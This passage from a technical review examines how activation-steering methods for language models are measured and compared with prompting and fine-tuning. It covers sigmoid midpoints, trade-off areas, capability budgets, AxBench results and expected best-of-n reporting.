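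On Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of the ratio, computed from the same answers, gave opposite results. The area version was 0.966 (95% interval 0.941 to 0.992), so steering appeared weaker in the agent. The version at the largest coefficient was 1.108 (1.060 to 1.166), so steering appeared stronger in the agent. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the single-coefficient ratio was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others.

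Pinto therefore fits an S-shaped curve and reports the coefficient at its midpoint. On Llama, the midpoint was 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent, so the agent needed about 21% more steering for half the effect. Ratios of midpoints also cancel the units. From chat to agent, the midpoint fell by 886 on Gemma 3 12B and by only 12.4 for one behavior on Qwen2.5 7B, but both agents needed about 62% of the chat coefficient.

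Midpoints fail when the response rises and then falls as the coefficient increases. In one test on an OLMo model, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and fell to about zero at 43 as the text collapsed. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37, where the text was already collapsing, and made the agent seem to need a coefficient 20 units higher than chat. Based on where the response actually crossed 0.5, the agent appeared to need a coefficient 3.6 units lower than chat. Pinto excluded this case from the main conclusions.

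Slopes and single points are more common than areas. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) ranks datasets by Tan and colleagues' slope and separately reports the share of samples that steering moves the wrong way. The share is necessary because two datasets can have the same slope even if steering slightly helps every sample in one but helps most samples and harms some in the other.

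*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) subtracts the unsteered trait score from the score at a coefficient of 2.5 and averages this gain over layers. By this measure, a trait whose score peaks at a coefficient of 1 and collapses by 2.5 could look resistant to steering. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) plots the full frontier of concept score against fluency, but its headline figure is the peak concept score, about 0.23 compared with 0.18 for an ordinary model. The peak doesn't show how fluent the text was at that setting.

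Studies in neighboring fields use hypervolume, but no prominent steering study seems to. *APEX* (2026), which trains image generators towards several goals, notes that the interpretation of hypervolume depends on the reference point. *MoMHa* (2026) applies hypervolume to the prompts and code that surround a language model, scoring them on accuracy, safety and token efficiency. Its method had the largest hypervolume of 15 variants (0.481), but a competitor scored slightly higher (0.0104 against 0.0098) on a related measure that counts only the volume no other variant covers.

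### Fixed quality and usable ranges in practice

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports trait expression at a coherence of 80 out of 100. The researchers used binary search to find coefficients with coherence just above and just below 80, then interpolated. This takes far fewer trials than a full sweep and compares all methods at the same quality. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as the coefficient rises, so noise can send it in the wrong direction.

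Agents or methods also can't be compared at a fixed target level if none of them reaches it. *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark for automated electron microscopy, tried ranking agents by how much radiation they needed to reach a score of 0.8. On some tasks no agent reached that score, so they all received the same value and the ranking became meaningless. Steering has the same problem when no coefficient produces the target level of behavior.

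Raj reports the largest behavior gain within three capability budgets, which allow accuracy to fall by 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A coefficient qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stays within the budget on each of three multiple-choice tests. Raj then tested the selected coefficients, unchanged, on new questions. The table covers 56 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction.

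| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero coefficient | Confirmed on new data | Confirmed share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% |

A reader who saw only the result for the strictest budget would conclude that CAA is rarely usable, though Raj acknowledges that noise may explain part of the low figure. If steering flips 4% of 1,500 answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction, the standard error of the change is √(0.04/1,500), or about 0.5 points. The lower end of a 95% interval is then about 1 point below the measured change, so a harmless coefficient would fail the 1-point budget about half the time on a single test.

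The budget also protects only the abilities it covers. With the coefficients chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic fell by an average of 10.2 points. That test had 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations.

The width of the usable range also depends on how the range is defined. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) takes the region where steering performance still rises with the coefficient and picks the largest coefficient in it. Without a quality floor, this region can include coefficients that damage the text. Raising the minimum behavior score from 50 to 70 shrinks A's usable range from 0.20 to 0.03 and leaves B with none.

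### Lessons from the ROC curve

Machine-learning researchers have long argued about averaging over operating points. A classifier gives each case a score, and a threshold turns the scores into decisions. The ROC curve plots the share of positive cases the classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this area for its probes because no single threshold is comparable across them. Steering coefficients are also hard to compare, so the area under a trade-off curve is attractive for steering too.

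David Hand (2009), in *Measuring Classifier Performance*, objected that the area under the curve can weigh errors differently for different classifiers. He assumed that users know how serious each kind of error is and choose the best threshold accordingly. The area is then an average loss over many possible levels of seriousness, but the weight on each level depends on the classifier's scores. Hand proposed a measure that uses the same weights for every classifier.

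Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in 2011 that the problem comes from assuming that thresholds are chosen optimally. If the threshold is instead set to the score of a randomly chosen case, the area corresponds to an expected loss whose weights don't depend on the classifier. Hand's objection therefore applies to some uses of the area but not others.

Hand's objection also applies to areas computed over the coefficient. With the shared grid, A has a quality of at least 80 for 57% of the sweep and B for 75%, so the average gives good text more weight for B than for A. Averaging over quality avoids this because every quality level counts equally for both methods. By the reply's reasoning, an average over the coefficient does have a meaning. It is how much of the behavior an operator would get, on average, by picking a coefficient from the range at random, though few operators choose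 one that way.

Medical statisticians often restrict the ROC area to a relevant range, such as low false-alarm rates in a screening test. McClish described how to do this in 1989. The steering equivalent is the quality range of 80–95. A restricted area uses fewer operating points, so it is noisier, and a researcher who picks the range after seeing the curves can choose one that favors a particular method. Researchers should base the range on the intended use and fix it before the sweep.

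A more flexible option is to weight the behavior score at each quality level by the share of users who need that level. If three-quarters of users need a quality of 90 and the rest accept 70, the weighted behavior score is 48.1 for A and 56.5 for B. With the proportions reversed, A scores 69.4 and B scores 59.5. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, any set of weights gives the same ranking.

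### Areas against single points

Reporting an area doesn't require choosing a coefficient, so it avoids that source of selection bias. An area can also be less noisy than a single score. If the five behavior scores in A's sweep have independent standard errors of 3 points, their average over the coefficient has a standard error of 1.4. Scores from the same prompts usually share some of their errors, which makes the reduction in noise smaller.

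Picking the best layer can inflate a score just as picking a coefficient can. *From Stories to Features* (2026) keeps the scores for every layer and strength and doesn't select a strength for each feature, but one of its plots shows the improvement at the best layer for each strength.

The main weakness of an area is that it doesn't describe a system anyone would run. A's average behavior score of 70.5 over quality 40–95 is what an operator would get by spreading answers evenly across that range, with an average quality of 67.5. A single setting with a quality of 67.5 would give a behavior score of about 80. An area can help a researcher compare many steering vectors over a range fixed in advance, but an operator needs the scores at the coefficient they will use.

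## How can steering be compared fairly with methods that have no coefficient?

A fair comparison gives every method a similar number of attempts and compares behavior at the same quality. Prompting and fine-tuning have no coefficient to sweep, so researchers often compare a single prompt or fine-tuned model with the best of a dozen or more steering strengths.

### Lucky scores and extra attempts

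Choosing the coefficient on separate tuning prompts removes selection bias, but steering still has the advantage of more attempts. The best of 14 coefficients is usually better than a typical one, and the gain carries over to new prompts. Prompting would gain in the same way if researchers tried more wordings. If the true scores of different wordings had a standard deviation of 0.1 on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2, the best of 14 would score about 0.17 above the average, and a researcher with enough tuning data could find it.

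An operator who plans to steer will tune the coefficient, so the tuned score is the right estimate of how well steering will work. But they would also rewrite a prompt that didn't work, so comparing a tuned coefficient with a first-draft prompt understates what prompting can do.

### AxBench: 14 factors against one prompt

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a prompt for each concept, directing the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of context. They also fine-tuned the models on 72 example answers per concept. Prompting and fine-tuning have no factor to choose, so the team scored one answer from each method per test instruction. For each steering method, they also generated 70 answers per concept to tune the factor, trying 14 factors on five instructions.

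| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (steering) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means (steering) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder (steering) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

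LoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. The results for full fine-tuning cover only 20 concepts because the method takes so much compute.

Prompting scored higher even though the search over factors favored steering, so unequal tuning can't explain the gap. Choosing among several prompts would probably have widened the gap. Its size depends on the model, since ReFT-r1 came fairly close to prompting on the smaller model but reached only about half of prompting's score on the larger one.

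Other tuning decisions didn't favor steering. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for ReFT-r1 by how well the vector detected a concept in text, not by how well it steered. Settings chosen for steering might have narrowed the gap.

The concept labels may also have put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage. AxBench takes its concepts from automatically written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. If a description is wrong, steering with the feature produces something else and scores zero for the concept, but a prompt containing the description can still succeed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the low scores.

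### A reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabeled the features and got much higher scores. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features active in posts with the tag and inactive in others. After dropping rare tags and features that had little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches per forum.

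They tested each match on Gemma 2 9B with 20 instructions and 20 strengths, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. They chose the strength by four-fold cross-validation and repeated this ten times. They used the same 20 instructions to choose the strength and to report scores, but never used an instruction for both within one split, so the choice of strength shouldn't inflate the scores. Steering still had a much larger budget, with 400 answers per feature compared with 20 for prompting.

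With labels from several of the forums, sparse autoencoders scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored below prompting, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that they "*can* outperform simple baselines" overstates the results.

The new way of choosing strengths probably explains little of the improvement. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, not once for all features as Jørgensen and Hansen write, so the two studies differ less on this point than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original labels, and the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. If the new way of choosing strengths had caused the improvement, these features should have improved too.

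The choice of features and labels seems to matter more. Features that passed the new selection steered better than random ones even when both groups kept their original labels. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, so the selected concepts may be easier. LoRA might have improved on them too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train it on their concepts, and its score comes from AxBench's. The result shows that well-chosen features can steer much better than AxBench's average, but not that they match LoRA on the same task.

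Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the labeling method's own settings by hand to raise the concept score. They used one layer and seven forums for this and held out another layer and four forums. Holding these out was a sensible precaution, but the hand-tuning still adds to the tuning budget for steering, and the prompts received no equivalent tuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. That training takes far more compute than any sweep. The training matters to a researcher who wants to know how well a feature represents a concept. But an operator starts with a model that has already been trained, so the training isn't a reason to discount prompting in a practical choice between methods.

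### Steering and prompting at equal coherence

*Steer Like the LLM* starts from what a prompt does to the activations. The researchers ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same push everywhere. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), computes a separate strength for every token:

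h ← h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are learned. In the version below, training brings the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The coefficient α still sets the overall strength, so the researchers can plot trait expression against coherence.

One study compared PSR with prompting on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. It used two points on each steering curve, one where coherence was fixed at 80 and one where coherence matched that of prompting.

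| Method | Coherence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 80 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Difference of means | same as prompting | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 80 | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| PSR, one layer | same as prompting | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| PSR, all layers | 80 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |
| PSR, all layers | same as prompting | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
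| Prompting | its own | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering and prompting can be compared fairly only when the text they produce is equally coherent. On Qwen, difference of means expresses the traits less than half as strongly as prompting does when its coherence matches prompting's. Even this method seems to beat prompting, by 74.8 to 71.6, when its coherence is allowed to fall to 80, which is lower than prompting's.

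In the fair comparison, PSR at all layers beats prompting on all three models, by 12 points on Qwen but by only about 1 point on the Llama models. A 1-point lead is too small to mean much with 20 test questions per trait. Selection bias is probably not a serious problem here, because α is chosen to reach a given coherence rather than to maximize the trait score.

The training data give PSR another advantage. For each trait, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompted answers, using five versions of the prompt, and discarded those that expressed the trait weakly or had poor coherence. PSR therefore learned only from answers where prompting worked, but the score for prompting also includes answers where it failed. Fine-tuning a model on the same filtered answers would show how much of PSR's lead comes from the filtering. An easier check would be to choose the best of the five prompts on tuning questions.

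*Steer Like the LLM* also tested steering and prompting together on formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas. A script checked whether each answer complied. The researchers fixed α at 1 for PSR, so neither method involved a sweep over coefficients. The table shows percent compliance, then coherence, for a version of PSR that steers one layer and learns to reproduce the prompted answers themselves.

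| Model | Prompting | PSR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5, 84.6 | 62.8, 89.1 | 89.8, 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8, 88.6 | 54.9, 89.5 | 83.2, 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8, 81.5 | 62.7, 87.6 | 85.5, 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7, 94.8 | 66.1, 95.5 | 93.1, 94.6 |

On Gemma 2 9B, adding steering to the prompt raised compliance by 7 points and hardly changed coherence. On Mistral, it raised compliance by 24 points and lowered coherence by 6. These are single measurements rather than trade-off curves, so we can't tell whether a more forceful prompt would have achieved the same compliance and coherence.

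Some of these instructions also suit prompting better. A prompt can ask for exactly three sections, but a single vector for "several sections" can't specify the number. One-layer PSR beat prompting on one of the four models with all the instructions included, and on two when the instructions that need such details were excluded.

### When neither side has a sweep

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared one steering setting with one simple prompt. For steering, they used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that picks sparse-autoencoder features and their target values from a description of the behavior. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions while steered or prompted to be, for example, funny, empathetic or misleading. A language model scored behavior and coherence, each out of 5.

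On the 8-billion-parameter model, Auto Steer scored higher than prompting for behavior (3.34 vs. 2.98) but lower for coherence (2.24 vs. 4.62) and accuracy (46% vs. 66%). Using both together gave 3.86 for behavior, 2.52 for coherence and 53% accuracy, which is better than Auto Steer alone on all three measures.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting has the best overall balance. That is reasonable for a user who needs correct answers, but the comparison is between two methods at very different levels of quality. Weaker steering might have kept most of the accuracy. A more forceful prompt might have changed the behavior more, especially on the 70-billion-parameter model, where the prompt raised the behavior score only from 3.09 to 3.11 and Auto Steer reached 3.57. Without a sweep over steering strengths and prompts, the results can't show which method has the better trade-off.

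### Giving prompts and fine-tuned models a curve

AxBench scores also suggest that a single prompt may understate how well prompting can work. When *Steer Like the LLM* repeated the benchmark on Gemma 2 2B, PSR at all layers scored 0.871 overall and prompting scored 0.720. Prompting scored lower than PSR on the concept (0.72 against 1.06) but higher on relevance to the instruction (1.76 against 1.43). The prompt produced relevant answers with too little of the concept, so a prompt that emphasized the concept more might have scored higher overall.

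A researcher can vary the strength of prompting by writing prompts of graded intensity. For example, the prompts could ask the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge if it fits, once in every answer, or in every paragraph. Each prompt gives one point on a trade-off curve. The curve plots behavior against quality, so the levels of prompting don't need a natural spacing.

Suppose three such prompts give quality scores of 94, 90 and 82 and behavior scores of 35, 62 and 78. A paper that tested only the mildest prompt would report a behavior score of 35 for prompting and 60 for method A at a coefficient of 0.4. The middle prompt beats method A at that coefficient on both scores. Method A is still useful to someone who needs a behavior score of 80, which none of the three prompts reaches.

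**A scaled fine-tuning update** gives a fine-tuned model something close to a coefficient. Fine-tuning changes the original weights W₀ by an amount ΔW, and a researcher can multiply this change by a number λ before adding it:

W = W₀ + λΔW

Fine-tuning can be given a coefficient by multiplying its weight change, ΔW, by a factor λ before adding it to the original weights. Setting λ = 0 gives the original model, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between usually weaken the new behavior, and values above 1 may strengthen it until the text degrades. LoRA stores ΔW separately from the original weights, so one training run is enough for the whole sweep. Intermediate values need testing because the output doesn't change in proportion to λ.

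**Choosing among several prompts** gives prompting the same tuning budget as steering without requiring a trade-off curve. With AxBench's 70 tuning answers per concept, a researcher could try 14 prompts on five instructions each, pick the best by the same overall score, and test it on the other five instructions. A language model can easily write the 14 prompts. The choice of prompt would be affected by the same noise as the choice of steering factor.

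### Reporting results at equal budgets

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected score of the best model after n tuning attempts, for every n up to the number actually tried. This is called expected validation performance because it uses scores from the tuning data. They found that which model performs best depends on the number of attempts, and that one earlier comparison had given its baselines too few.

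To calculate it, sort the N scores from lowest to highest as v₁, …, v_N. The expected best of n is

Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all sets of n settings in which vᵢ is the highest score.

For example, suppose four prompts score 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95 on the tuning instructions, and four coefficients score 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 1.00.

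| Settings tried | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.825 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.892 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

Prompting is better with up to three attempts, and steering is better with four. Comparing the best coefficient with an average prompt would give 1.000 against 0.825 and greatly overstate steering's lead.

The formula in *Show Your Work* differs from the one above because it allows the same setting to count more than once among the n attempts. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed that the original estimate tends to be too low and derived an unbiased alternative. They also found that bootstrapped confidence intervals for the original estimate were poor. In the example, the original formula gives 0.915 for four prompts and 0.854 for four coefficients, so it would put prompting ahead at every budget.

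The calculation assumes that researchers try settings in random order, but a steering coefficient has a natural order. A binary search can find a good value in fewer attempts than random choice, so the measure may understate how well steering performs at small budgets. The tuning scores also still contain selection bias, so the researcher should score the setting chosen at each budget on test prompts as well.

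An attempt also takes more computation with some methods than with others. Trying another coefficient or prompt means generating and scoring a few answers, while trying another learning rate means training a model again. Plotting the score against computing time or total cost would account for this. The comparison should count training data too, such as the 72 example answers per concept in AxBench or the 1,000 prompted answers per trait for PSR.

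A simpler approach is to fix the coefficient in advance, so that steering gets no more attempts than the prompt on each new concept. The FLAS comparison described earlier uses one flow time for every concept and one prompt per concept. *Steer Like the LLM* sets α to 1 on the format instructions. Neither comparison accounts for the effort spent developing the method.
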